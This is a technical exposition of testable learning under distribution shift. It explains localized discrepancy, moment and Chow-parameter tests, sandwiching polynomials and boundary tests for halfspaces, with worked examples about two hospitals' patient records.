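Discrepancy can also guide training. Mansour and colleagues propose reweighting A's records to minimize their discrepancy from B's, then training on the weighted records. But as Stavropoulos points out, reweighting can raise the joint error by an arbitrary amount, and nobody can observe the increase without labels from B. In the smoking example, giving A's smokers half the total weight reduces the discrepancy from 0.2 to 0, but it raises $\lambda$ from 0.43 to 0.57 and the weighted training error of the rule predicting that nobody returns from 0.13 to 0.15. The bound therefore falls only from 0.76 to 0.72. TDS learners avoid this problem by leaving the training distribution unchanged.

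### Localized discrepancy

Discrepancy still depends on pairs of classifiers that are irrelevant to the model in question. If A's data place an age threshold near 65, it hardly matters how many of B's patients are between 20 and 30, but the pair of thresholds at 20 and 30 can make the discrepancy large.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, departed from this by comparing the other classifiers only with the one under evaluation. Their disparity discrepancy keeps $h$ fixed and takes the largest increase in $h$'s disagreement with any classifier in the class. The derivation above still works, because it applies the discrepancy only to the pair $h$ and $f^*$. The paper's multiclass version also led to a training method that did well in experiments on domain adaptation.

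A year later, in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020) also dropped from the comparison every classifier whose training error exceeds a chosen number $r$. The bound remains valid if $r$ is greater than $\lambda$, because $f^*$ has training error at most $\lambda$ and so stays in the comparison. If $r$ is too small, the comparison may omit $f^*$, and the bound computed from the smaller discrepancy may then be lower than the true error.

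This change can have a large effect. In one example, data on a line form two clusters, centred at $-10$ and $8$ in the training data and at $-8$ and $10$ in the test data. These could be healthy and ill patients whose readings are all 2 units higher at B because its instrument is calibrated differently. A threshold near 0 separates the clusters at both hospitals. The discrepancy is at least 0.68, because the shift has a big effect on a threshold through the middle of a cluster, but the localized version is below 0.001. In another example, the training points fill a square and the test points all lie on a line through it, as if one of two measurements had the same value for every patient at B. The discrepancy is 1, but the localized version is 0 for every $r$ below 1/4 if the true rule depends only on the other measurement.

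Unlike total variation and discrepancy, localized discrepancy depends on the direction of transfer. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a true threshold at 0.5, one population spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and another concentrated in a narrow band around 0.5. Let the band be $[0.45,0.55]$ and $r=0.02$. The discrepancy is 0.9 in both directions. If A has the narrow population, the localized discrepancy is 0, because A's records determine the threshold very precisely. If B has the narrow population, it is 0.36, because a small error in the threshold affects many of B's patients.

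Localization also reduces the number of records needed. In the sample bounds of Zhang and colleagues, the leading term for A's records is multiplied by $\sqrt{2r}$, which is 0.2 for $r=0.02$. *Best-Effort Adaptation* objects that local discrepancies of this kind cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation, so the bounds give no usable algorithm. Zhang and colleagues do show how to replace the set of classifiers with training error at most $r$ with a slightly larger set determined by A's sample. But they need $r>\lambda$, which no one can verify without labels from B, and they give no efficient way to find the largest increase. The objection is weakest in the realizable setting, where $\lambda=0$ and any positive $r$ satisfies this condition.

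Chandrasekaran and colleagues generalised the idea and made it into something that an algorithm can test. Their definition has a neighbourhood function $\mathbf N$, which assigns to each classifier $\hat f$ that the training algorithm might return a set $\mathbf N(\hat f)$ of classifiers from the class $\mathcal C$. The localized discrepancy from $D$ to $D'$ is

$$\mathrm{disc}_{\hat f,\mathbf N}(D,D')=\sup_{f\in\mathbf N(\hat f)}\Big(\Pr_{D'}[\hat f(x)\ne f(x)]-\Pr_D[\hat f(x)\ne f(x)]\Big).$$

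The distance doesn't take an absolute value, so it counts only increases in disagreement from training to test data. The neighbourhood need not depend on training error. It can contain, for example, the halfspaces whose weight vectors make a small angle with that of $\hat f$.

### Training first, then testing

With this definition, a TDS learner has four steps:

1. A trains a classifier $\hat f$ on its labelled records.
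2. A uses a training algorithm that provably places $f^*$ in $\mathbf N(\hat f)$, except with small probability.
3. B tests on its unlabelled records whether the localized discrepancy is at most $\epsilon$.
4. B accepts $\hat f$ if the test passes, and otherwise rejects.

The error bound follows from the same three inequalities as before. The only disagreement that matters is between $\hat f$ and $f^*$, and it grows by at most $\epsilon$ from A to B because $f^*$ lies in the neighbourhood. The test error is therefore at most $\mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(\hat f)+\lambda+\epsilon$. In the realizable setting, it is at most the training error plus $\epsilon$.

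Chandrasekaran and colleagues require the test to pass with probability at most 1/4 if the localized discrepancy exceeds $\epsilon$, and at least 3/4 if $D'=D$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 37 repetitions on fresh records from B reduces the test's failure probability from 0.25 to below 0.01. Unlike the vote among TDS learners, this vote leaves the error bound unchanged, because every repetition tests the same $\hat f$. The bound on the total failure probability must also include the probability that training failed to place $f^*$ in the neighbourhood.

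The separation also suits the two hospitals, because A can use a lot of computing time for training, while B, which may have much less, needs only the finished classifier, its own records and a description of $D$. If B's population changes next year, B can run the test again without asking A to retrain.

The hard part is choosing the neighbourhood. If $\mathbf N(\hat f)$ contains only $\hat f$, the localized discrepancy is always 0 and B has nothing to test, but A must find $f^*$ exactly. When $\mathbf N(\hat f)$ is the whole class, it always contains $f^*$, so A can use any ordinary learning algorithm, but B has to rule out an increase in disagreement between $\hat f$ and every classifier in the class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues rule this out for some classes by comparing Chow parameters. They and others also build intermediate neighbourhoods from angles, subspaces and distances to the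 boundary.

Estimating the localized discrepancy between worst-case sets can remain NP-hard even when $\hat f$ is fixed. One of the two classifiers in the first half of the hardness proof is constant, so the same reduction applies when $\hat f$ is that classifier and the neighbourhood is the whole class. The efficient tests therefore rely on assumptions about $D$, a smaller neighbourhood, or both. They also rely on being allowed to reject populations that are different but harmless.

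### An example with thresholds

Suppose each record is one number $x$ between 0 and 1, which we can read as age divided by 100. A's patients are spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and B's over $[0,0.5]$, so B has nobody over 50. The class contains all rules of the form "positive above $t$", and one of these rules is correct for both hospitals.

The total variation distance is 0.5, because all of B's patients are under 50 but only half of A's are. The discrepancy is also 0.5, because two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, and the interval from 0.5 to 1 contains half of A's patients and none of B's. The resulting bound on test error is 50% even for a model with no training error.

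Now suppose A has learned a threshold of 0.8 and knows that the true one is within 0.02 of it. Every threshold between 0.78 and 0.82 gives the same label to all of B's patients, so the localized discrepancy is 0. If A has instead learned a threshold of 0.3 and the true one is 0.28, 2% of A's patients but 4% of B's lie between the two. The localized discrepancy is then 0.02. The learned rule disagrees with the true one on at most 2% of A's patients, and adding the discrepancy shows that its test error is at most $0.02+0.02=0.04$.

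| | Learned threshold 0.8 | Learned threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discrepancy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disparity discrepancy (any threshold allowed) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Localized discrepancy (thresholds within 0.02) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Resulting bound on the test error | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Largest test error possible | 0 | 0.04 |

With $\epsilon=0.05$, a learner that tests localized discrepancy can accept both models, but one that requires a discrepancy of at most 0.05 must reject both. B has little work to do. For the model with threshold 0.3, it needs only the ages of its patients who are between 28 and 32.

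A can make the neighbourhood narrower if it has more labelled records. If A sets its threshold at the age of its youngest positive patient, the threshold is more than 0.02 too high only if no record falls within 0.02 above the true threshold. With 228 labelled records, the probability of that is below 1%. To reduce the margin to 0.002 with the same confidence, A needs about 2,300 records.

The extra records matter if B's patients are close to the threshold. Suppose B's patients are spread evenly between ages 28 and 32. For the learned threshold of 0.3 and a margin of 0.02, the localized discrepancy is 0.48, because the interval from 0.28 to 0.3 contains half of B's patients but only 2% of A's. The learner has to reject, and the model might be wrong for half of B's patients. With a margin of 0.002, the localized discrepancy is 0.048, the test error is at most 0.05, and the learner can accept.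 For the model with threshold 0.8, the localized discrepancy at this hospital is 0 with either margin.

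## Testing with moments and polynomials

Klivans and colleagues compare averages to avoid checking classifiers one by one. Their first general test uses moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. The degree-1 moments are the means of the coordinates, and the degree-2 moments then determine the variances and correlations. Under the standard Gaussian, for example, $x_1x_2$ has mean 0 and $x_1^4$ has mean 3. Under the uniform distribution on the hypercube, every product of distinct coordinates has mean 0.

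### The moment test

The test has a degree $k$, a tolerance $\Delta$ and a bound $M$ on the size of coefficients.

1. B averages every monomial of degree at most $2k$ over its records.
2. If any of these averages differs from its value under $D$ by more than $\Delta$, the learner rejects.
3. Otherwise, A fits a polynomial $\hat p$ of degree at most $k$ to its labels by least squares, which means minimizing the average of $(y-p(x))^2$ over all such polynomials with coefficients between $-M$ and $M$.
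4. The learner accepts and returns $\hat f=\mathrm{sign}(\hat p)$.

With 100 entries per record and $k=2$, A fits 5,151 coefficients and B checks about 4.6 million averages.

B's part of the work doesn't use A's labels or model. If A later fits a second polynomial to a different outcome, such as death instead of readmission, B doesn't have to repeat the comparison, as long as the true rule for the new outcome belongs to the same class. The total failure probability then has to cover both outcomes.

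### Why matched moments carry over to B

The proof starts from the fact that the squared difference of two polynomials is itself a polynomial. Take two risk scores, $p_1(x)=x_1$ and $p_2(x)=(x_1+x_2)/2$. Their squared difference is

$$(p_1(x)-p_2(x))^2=\tfrac14\big(x_1^2-2x_1x_2+x_2^2\big),$$

so its average depends on only three moments. If both coordinates have mean square 1 and the average of $x_1x_2$ is 0, the average squared difference is 0.5. If the average of $x_1x_2$ at B is 0.2 instead, it is 0.4. Anyone who knows B's moments of degree 2 therefore knows how far apart any two linear scores are at B, without looking at the scores patient by patient.

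Klivans and colleagues call the general version the transfer lemma. Let $\hat D'$ be the uniform distribution on B's sample, and suppose that all its moments of degree at most $2k$ are within $\Delta$ of those of $D$. Then for any two polynomials $p_1,p_2$ of degree at most $k$ with coefficients between $-M$ and $M$,

$$\Big|\mathbb E_{\hat D'}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big]-\mathbb E_{D}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big]\Big|\le M^2d^{4k}\Delta .$$

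To prove this, we expand $(p_1-p_2)^2$ into at most $d^{2k}$ monomials, each with a coefficient of at most $M^2d^{2k}$ in absolute value. Replacing $D$ with $\hat D'$ changes the average of each monomial by at most $\Delta$, and multiplying these three numbers gives the bound.

### From polynomials to the true rule

The lemma compares two polynomials, but the learner has to compare $\hat p$ with the true rule $f^*$, which is usually not a polynomial of low degree. Since $f^*(x)^2=1$,

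$$(\hat p-f^*)^2=\hat p^2-2\hat p f^*+1 .$$

B's moments determine the average of $\hat p^2$. They don't determine the average of $\hat p f^*$, and B can't estimate it without labels.

The proof therefore needs a polynomial that can stand in for $f^*$ at both hospitals. It isn't enough for the polynomial to be close to $f^*$ on average at A, because it could be far off for a kind of patient who is rare at A and common at B. Sandwiching polynomials avoid this. A classifier $f$ has $\epsilon'$-approximate $L_2$-sandwiching polynomials of degree $k$ under $D$ if there are polynomials $p_{\text{down}}$ and $p_{\text{up}}$ of degree at most $k$ with

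$$p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)\ \text{ for every possible } x,\qquad \mathbb E_D\big[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\big]\le\epsilon' .$$

The first condition holds for every record, including those that never occur at A, so $f^*$ is always at least as close to $p_{\text{down}}$ as $p_{\text{up}}$ is. The transfer lemma bounds the distance between $p_{\text{up}}$ and $p_{\text{down}}$ at B.

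#### Decision trees as an example

Suppose the records have yes-or-no entries, $D$ is uniform, and $f$ is a decision tree with $s$ leaves. Klivans and colleagues cut the tree off after $k$ questions. They get $p_{\text{up}}$ by replacing everything below the cut with the label $+1$, and $p_{\text{down}}$ by replacing it with $-1$. A tree with at most $k$ questions on each path is a polynomial of degree at most $k$, because each path corresponds to a product of at most $k$ factors of the form $(1\pm x_i)/2$.

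The two shortened trees differ only for patients whose path reaches the cut. A uniformly random patient reaches any given node at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, and at most $s$ such nodes have something below them, so the trees differ with probability at most $s2^{-k}$. Where they differ, they differ by 2, so the average squared difference is at most $4s2^{-k}$. A degree of $\log_2(4s/\epsilon')$, rounded up, is enough to keep this at or below $\epsilon'$.

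#### The error bound

In the realizable setting, where A's labels are exactly $f^*$, the argument is a chain of triangle inequalities. The distance between two functions is the square root of their average squared difference. Klivans and colleagues choose $\Delta=\epsilon'/(M^2d^{4k})$, so the distance between two polynomials is at most $a=\sqrt{\epsilon'}$ larger on B's sample than under $D$.

1. At A, $p_{\text{down}}$ is within $a$ of $f^*$. The least-squares fit $\hat p$ does almost as well. Allowing for sampling error and an imperfect fit, it is within $4a$ of $f^*$.
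2. So $\hat p$ and $p_{\text{down}}$ are within $5a$ of each other at A, and within $6a$ on B's sample.
3. The polynomials $p_{\text{up}}$ and $p_{\text{down}}$ are within $a$ of each other at A and within $2a$ on B's sample. Because $f^*$ lies between them, it is also within $2a$ of $p_{\text{down}}$ on B's sample.
4. Adding these distances, $\hat p$ is within $8a$ of $f^*$ on B's sample, so the average of $(\hat p-f^*)^2$ there is at most $64\epsilon'$.
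5. Whenever the sign of $\hat p$ is wrong, $\hat p$ differs from $f^*$ by at least 1. The classifier $\hat f$ therefore mislabels at most a share $64\epsilon'$ of the sample.

If B's sample is large enough, the error on B's whole population exceeds the error on the sample by at most another $\epsilon'$. With $\epsilon'=\epsilon/100$, the test error is at most $0.65\epsilon$. The argument also works with noisy labels, but the bound becomes $32\lambda+\epsilon$.

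### What the theorem assumes, and what it costs

The theorem that Klivans and colleagues prove has three conditions:

- *Sandwiching.* Every classifier in the class has $\epsilon'$-approximate $L_2$-sandwiching polynomials of degree at most $k$ under $D$, with coefficients between $-M$ and $M$.
- *Moment concentration.* In a sample of $m_{\text{conc}}$ or more records from $D$, all the moments are within $\Delta$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.
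- *Generalization.* For any labels on A's patients, a sample of $m_{\text{gen}}$ or more labelled records gives the average squared error of every such polynomial to within $\epsilon'$, again with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.

Soundness depends on the first and third conditions. Completeness depends on the second, because a learner that compares moments very strictly would otherwise reject B's records even when they come from $D$. The theorem states the second condition only for moments up to degree $k$, but the algorithm compares moments up to degree $2k$, so completeness requires the condition up to degree $2k$. The learner still runs in time $d^{O(k)}$ for both the standard Gaussian and the uniform distribution on the hypercube.

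The tolerance $\Delta$ is extremely small, only $10^{-19}$ when $d=100$, $k=2$, $M=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. On yes-or-no records, the average of a product over $m$ records typically differs from its true value by about $1/\sqrt m$, so B would need about $10^{38}$ records to keep the error that small. The tolerance is so small because the proof covers the worst case, in which every coefficient is as large as possible and all the errors add up.

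The degree also grows quickly. For a decision tree with 100 leaves and $\epsilon=0.1$, $\epsilon'$ is 0.001 and the construction above needs $k=19$. B would then compare products of up to 38 of the 100 entries, and there are more than $10^{28}$ such products. The factor of 100 between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ adds 6 or 7 to $k$, and the test doubles the degree because it works with squares.

### Comparing Chow parameters

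The square also makes the sandwiching condition harder to meet. Suppose $p_{\text{up}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{down}}$ by 100 for one in a thousand of A's patients and equals it for the rest. The average difference is only 0.1, but the average squared difference is 10. The weaker condition

$$\mathbb E_D\big[p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}\big]\le\epsilon$$

is called $L_1$-sandwiching. Researchers already knew that it suffices for testable agnostic learning, where the learner has labels from the population of interest. Whether it also suffices for TDS learning remained open after the first paper.

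The moment test can't use it directly. The average of $p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}$ is a combination of moments, so it carries over to B. But the proof also needs the distance between $\hat p$ and $p_{\text{down}}$ to carry over, and the absolute difference $|\hat p-p_{\text{down}}|$ is in general not a polynomial.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed in 2024 that $L_1$-sandwiching is enough if the test uses the trained classifier $\hat f$. B has both $\hat f$ and its own records, so it can run $\hat f$ on every patient and average the product of $\hat f(x)$ and each low-degree monomial. These averages are the Chow parameters of $\hat f$. The degree-0 parameter is the mean of $\hat f$, which determines the share of patients it labels positive. The degree-1 parameters measure how the label varies with each coordinate.

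#### Why they determine the disagreement

Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, so the product $\hat f(x)f(x)$ is $+1$ where two classifiers agree and $-1$ where they disagree. Under any distribution,

$$\Pr[\hat f\ne f]=\frac{1-\mathbb E[\hat f f]}{2} .$$

To show that the disagreement has not increased at B, it is therefore enough to show that $\mathbb E[\hat f f]$ has not fallen. B doesn't know $f$, but if $f$ has sandwiching polynomials, then for every record

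$$\hat f f\ \ge\ \frac{p_{\text{down}}-p_{\text{up}}}{2}+\hat f\,\frac{p_{\text{down}}+p_{\text{up}}}{2} .$$

We can check this for each value of $\hat f$. If $\hat f=1$, the right-hand side is $p_{\text{down}}$, which is at most $f$. If $\hat f=-1$, it is $-p_{\text{up}}$, which is at most $-f$.

Call the right-hand side $g$. Its first term is a polynomial, so its average depends only on plain moments. Its second term is $\hat f$ times a polynomial, so its average depends only on Chow parameters. If both sets of averages match up to the degree of the polynomials, $g$ has the same average at B as at A. At A, $g$ is below $\hat f f$ by at most $p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}$ on any record. Writing $\eta=\mathbb E_D[p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}]$, we get

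$$\mathbb E_{D'}[\hat f f]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{D'}[g]\ =\ \mathbb E_D[g]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_D[\hat f f]-\eta ,$$

and therefore

$$\Pr_{D'}[\hat f\ne f]\le\Pr_D[\hat f\ne f]+\frac{\eta}{2} .$$

In practice the averages match only approximately, which adds a small error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a slightly different inequality that involves only $\hat f p_{\text{up}}$, so they get a larger constant in front of $\eta$.

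The inequality holds for every $f$ in the class, so it bounds the localized discrepancy when the neighbourhood is the whole class. The general bound from the previous section, $\lambda$ plus the training error plus $\epsilon$, then applies to any $\hat f$, even a neural network. The moment test, by contrast, covers only the sign of A's least-squares polynomial.

#### What the tester estimates

For every monomial of degree at most $k$, the algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues checks both the plain moment and the Chow parameter, and it rejects if either is off by $\epsilon/(Md^{2k})$ or more. Their overview describes only the comparison of Chow parameters, but the algorithm also checks the plain moments because the proof requires $p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}}$ to be small on average at B as well as at A.

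Completeness again requires these averages to be close to their true values in a sample from $D$. Including the classifier's output doesn't make this harder, because multiplying a monomial by $+1$ or $-1$ doesn't change its square, and the average square limits the sampling error. Stavropoulos states the requirement more generally, for a monomial multiplied by any variable $z$ between $-1$ and $1$. Setting $z=1$ gives the plain moments, $z=\hat f(x)$ gives the Chow parameters of the classifier, and $z=y$ gives the corresponding averages for A's labels.

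The new test needs a much lower degree for decision trees. The shortened trees differ by 2 with probability at most $s2^{-k}$, so $\eta/2$ is at most $s2^{-k}$. With 100 leaves, degree 10 keeps the increase in disagreement below 0.1, apart from sampling error. There are about $2\times10^{13}$ products of up to 10 out of 100 entries, which is far fewer than the $10^{28}$ in the moment test but still far too many to compute.

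A decision tree with at most two questions on each path is exactly a polynomial of degree at most 2, so we can take $p_{\text{up}}=p_{\text{down}}=f$ and $\eta=0$. With 100 yes-or-no entries, there are 5,051 Chow parameters up to degree 2, which is a manageable number. But the tolerance in the general proof is $10^{-9}$ for $M=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and meeting it would still take about $10^{18}$ records.

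For these trees, however, a more careful argument needs far fewer records. The squares of the coefficients of $f$ add up to 1, because $f^2=1$ and different products of entries are uncorrelated under the uniform distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\mathbb E[\hat f f]$ changes by at most the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the Chow parameters. With half a million records from $D$, sampling error makes this square root about 0.1, so disagreement changes by at most 0.05. A test that adds up the squared differences, instead of checking each one separately, could therefore work with a sample that a large hospital network might have.

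### An example with three findings

Suppose each record has three yes-or-no findings, coded as $+1$ if present and $-1$ if absent. At A, all eight combinations are equally common. The classifier $\hat f$ is the majority function, which labels a patient positive if at least two findings are present. B's patients are spread evenly over the four combinations with $x_1x_2x_3=1$, so each has either one finding or all three.

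| Average | At A (uniform) | At B |
|---|---|---|
| $x_i$, for each finding | 0 | 0 |
| $x_ix_j$, for each pair | 0 | 0 |
| $\hat f$ | 0 | −1/2 |
| $\hat f x_i$, for each finding | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each finding is present in half of B's patients and no two findings are correlated, so all plain moments of degree 1 and 2 match A's. But only one of the four combinations at B has a majority of findings present, so the classifier labels a quarter of B's patients positive, compared with half of A's. The classifier's mean output therefore falls from 0 to $-1/2$, which makes the Chow test reject.

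How much the shift matters depends on the true rule. If every patient is positive, $\hat f$ is wrong for half of A's patients and three quarters of B's. If the true label depends only on whether the first finding is present, $\hat f$ is wrong for a quarter of the patients at both hospitals. The test is right to reject when the class contains the constant rules, since B can't know which rule is true. If the class contains only the three rules based on a single finding, the shift is harmless. The degree-1 Chow parameters would be enough to show this, but the algorithm still rejects because it compares every average on its list.

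The moment test with $k=1$ compares plain moments up to degree 2, so it accepts B's population. This does not violate its guarantee, which covers only the polynomial that A fits by least squares. If the true rule is constant or depends on a single finding, it is a polynomial of degree 1. With enough records and no label noise, A's fit then reproduces that rule rather than the majority function. The majority function equals $(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)/2$, which has degree 3, so its mean can change while all moments of degree 1 and 2 stay the same. To detect this shift from plain moments alone, B would have to compare moments up to degree 3, where the average of $x_1x_2x_3$ is 0 at A and 1 at B.

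### Run-times for different classes

Applying either test to a new class requires sandwiching polynomials for that class. Many of the constructions come from research on pseudorandomness, which studies how to replace truly random bits with bits that take less randomness to generate, while barely changing the average output of certain functions. If a class has sandwiching polynomials of degree $k$, any distribution that matches the moments of $D$ up to degree $k$ gives each function in the class nearly the same average as $D$ does. Results on fooling a class with matched moments therefore often provide the polynomials that a TDS learner needs.

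*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) gives the newest bounds. They cover classifiers that depend on only a few directions in the space of records, such as a rule based on three risk scores computed from 100 measurements. In the table, $n$ is the number of halfspaces or of relevant directions, $s$ is the size of a tree, formula or circuit, and $t$ is its depth. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds into only one other gate. The run-times in the 2026 rows follow from the paper's bound on the degree at $\epsilon=0.1$.

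| Class | Training marginal | Run-time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Uniform on the hypercube | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2024 |
| Boolean formulas | Uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\sqrt s\cdot O(\log(s/\epsilon))^{5t/2}}$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2024 |
| Constant-depth circuits | Uniform on the hypercube | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))^{O(t)}}$ | Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024 |
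| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2024 |
| Intersections of $n$ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\tilde O(n^6/\epsilon^2)}$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2024 |
| Intersections of $n$ halfspaces | Gaussian | $d^{\tilde O(n^3)}$ at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2026 |
| Any function of $n$ halfspaces | Gaussian | $d^{\tilde O(n^5)}$ at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2026 |
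| Convex sets in $n$ directions | Gaussian | $d^{\tilde O(n^5)}$ at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2026 |
| Degree-2 threshold functions | Gaussian or uniform on the hypercube | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^9)}$ | Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024 |
| Degree-$q$ threshold functions in $n$ directions | Gaussian | $d^{\tilde O(q^6n^5)}$ at $\epsilon=0.1$ | Klivans and colleagues, 2026 |

The change from $L_2$ to $L_1$ made the most difference for circuits. The first paper covered only formulas, and for a formula of size $s$ the exponent had a factor of $\sqrt s$, which is 100 when $s = 10{,}000$. The $L_1$ bound replaces $\sqrt s$ with a power of $\log s$, and $\log_2 10{,}000$ is about 13. That power grows with the circuit's depth, so the bound is useful mainly for shallow circuits. For halfspaces, intersections and decision trees, the Chow test has a similar run-time to the moment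 test but a better error guarantee.

### What determines the exponent

The exponent is the degree of the sandwiching polynomials, up to a constant factor. For decision trees the degree is logarithmic, because each further question halves the share of patients who reach a given node. A halfspace needs a much higher degree, because a low-degree polynomial changes too gradually to closely follow the label's jump from $-1$ to $+1$ at the boundary.

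Combining several halfspaces raises the degree further. For an intersection of $n$ halfspaces, the 2024 construction uses a polynomial that lies above each halfspace's 0/1 labels and multiplies the $n$ polynomials. The errors accumulate in the product, so each factor must have an average error of about $\epsilon/n^2$, which requires degree $\tilde O(n^5/\epsilon^2)$. The product therefore has degree $\tilde O(n^6/\epsilon^2)$. For an arbitrary function of $n$ halfspaces, the older approach writes the function as a decision tree that tests one halfspace at each node. The tree may have $2^n$ leaves, and the degree is exponential in $n$.

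The 2026 construction avoids this by treating the positive region as a single shape. It has two stages:

1. Widen the boundary into a strip of width $\rho$ on either side, and replace the jump with a slope of about $1/\rho$. One version of the new function lies above $f$ and the other lies below it, and both equal $f$ outside the strip.
2. Approximate each version by a polynomial inside a large ball of radius $R$. Then add a second polynomial that is tiny near the centre and very large outside the ball, so that the sum stays above $f$ (or below it, with the signs reversed) even for the most extreme records.

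The first stage works well if few of A's patients are near the boundary. Klivans and colleagues call a classifier's boundary $\sigma$-smooth if, for every $\rho$, the share of patients within distance $\rho$ of it is at most $\sigma\rho$. For a single halfspace under the Gaussian, $\sigma$ is at most 0.8, because the standard normal density never exceeds 0.4 and the strip is $2\rho$ wide. To keep the average gap near $\epsilon$, the strip can be about $\epsilon/\sigma$ wide, which makes the slope about $\sigma/\epsilon$.

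In the second stage, the required degree is roughly the radius times the slope divided by the accuracy, or $R\sigma/\epsilon^2$, if we leave out the dependence on $n$. The radius can't be small, because a polynomial of degree $k$ may grow like $(|x|/R)^k$ outside the ball. Under the Gaussian, the average of $|x_1|^k$ is roughly $k^{k/2}$, so $R$ has to be about $\sqrt k$ to keep rare extreme records from dominating the average. Setting $k=\sqrt k\,\sigma/\epsilon^2$ gives $k=\sigma^2/\epsilon^4$. The theorem's bound for $L_1$-sandwiching under the Gaussian has the same form, with an additional factor for the number of directions:

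$$k\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2n^3}{\epsilon^4}\right).$$

For an intersection of $n$ halfspaces, $\sigma$ grows so slowly with $n$ that $\tilde O$ absorbs it, which gives the $n^3$ in the table. For an arbitrary function of $n$ halfspaces, the boundary consists of pieces of $n$ hyperplanes, so $\sigma$ is at most proportional to $n$, which gives $n^5$.

The new bound is sometimes worse. For a single halfspace it gives $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with the older $1/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new $n^3/\epsilon^4$ is smaller than the older $n^6/\epsilon^2$ only when $n^3$ exceeds $1/\epsilon^2$, which at $\epsilon=0.1$ means five or more halfspaces. The older bound for degree-2 threshold functions doesn't depend on $n$, so it can be better for a rule that uses all 100 measurements.

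The 2026 theorem covers any training marginal $D$ whose tails fall off faster than exponentially in every direction, as long as the boundary is smooth under $D$. Heavier tails require a larger ball and a higher degree. The bound becomes enormous for tails only slightly lighter than exponential, and the theorem gives no bound for exactly exponential tails, which the log-concave family allows.

For halfspaces under the Gaussian, any test that relies on sandwiching polynomials takes time at least $d^{\tilde\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)}$. This is because sandwiching polynomials are also approximating polynomials, and Klivans and colleagues note that approximating a halfspace with average error below $\epsilon$ takes degree $\tilde\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)$. In the realizable setting, a learner can be much faster if it first locates the boundary.

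## Testing where the classifier's boundary lies

A model that is nearly right at A can be wrong for most of B's patients only if many of them fall where the model and the true rule differ. For a halfspace, the two differ near the boundary, the hyperplane where the label changes. If A's labelled records determine the boundary to within a small margin, B only has to check that few of its patients fall inside that margin. With a single age threshold, the margin is an age interval. With 100 measurements, the margin is harder to describe, because a small error in the boundary's direction matters more for patients with extreme records.

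### Halfspaces through the origin

Two homogeneous halfspaces whose weight vectors form an angle $\theta$ disagree on the two opposite wedges between their hyperplanes. The standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the wedges contain a share $\theta/\pi$ of the patients drawn from it. For other isotropic log-concave distributions, the share is within a constant factor of $\theta$. So if two halfspaces rarely disagree at A, the angle between them is small.

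Klivans and colleagues use this fact in their learner for homogeneous halfspaces, which also works with noisy labels:

1. A splits its labelled records in two and runs a known agnostic learner on the first part. In polynomial time, this gives a direction $\hat w$ whose training error is at most a constant times opt, plus a small extra term.
2. A measures the error of $\hat w$ on the second part.
3. B uses the measured error as an angle and runs a test on its own records. If the test passes, every halfspace within that angle of $\hat w$ disagrees with it on at most a constant times that share of B's records.
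4. The learner returns $\mathrm{sign}(\hat w\cdot x)$ if the test passes, and otherwise rejects.

Let $w^*$ be the direction of $f^*$, the classifier that attains the joint error $\lambda$. If $\hat w$ is wrong for 2% of A's patients and $w^*$ for 1%, the two disagree on at most 3% of them. Under the Gaussian, the angle between them is at most $0.03\pi$, or 5.4 degrees. The test limits their disagreement at B to a constant times this angle. Adding the error of $f^*$ at B, which is at most $\lambda$, bounds the error of $\hat w$ there by $O(\lambda)+\epsilon$.

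In step 3, $w^*$ may lie outside the angle that B tests, because B measures only the error of $\hat w$ and $f^*$ may have training errors of its own. B can fix this by testing the angles $\epsilon, 2\epsilon, 4\epsilon$ and so on up to 45 degrees, with a smaller failure probability for each. One of these angles is then at least as large as the true angle and at most about twice as large, and B needs only about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ tests. If the true angle exceeds 45 degrees, $\lambda$ is so large that the bound is vacuous anyway.

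### A test with two checks

The test in step 3 is the one whose guarantee needs at least a hundred billion patients at $d=100$. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, describe a simpler one, which Gollakota and others had developed for testable agnostic learning. For an angle $\theta$, B does the following:

1. It computes the share of its records with $|\hat w\cdot x|\le 2\theta^{2/3}$, and rejects if this is more than $5\theta^{2/3}$.
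2. It computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which measures how widely the records spread in the direction where they spread most, and rejects if this is more than 2.
3. Otherwise it accepts.

Suppose A knows the direction to within 0.001 radians, so $\theta^{2/3}=0.01$. B counts the patients with $|\hat w\cdot x|\le0.02$. If B's population is Gaussian, about 1.6% of patients are in this band. The test rejects if more than 5% are.

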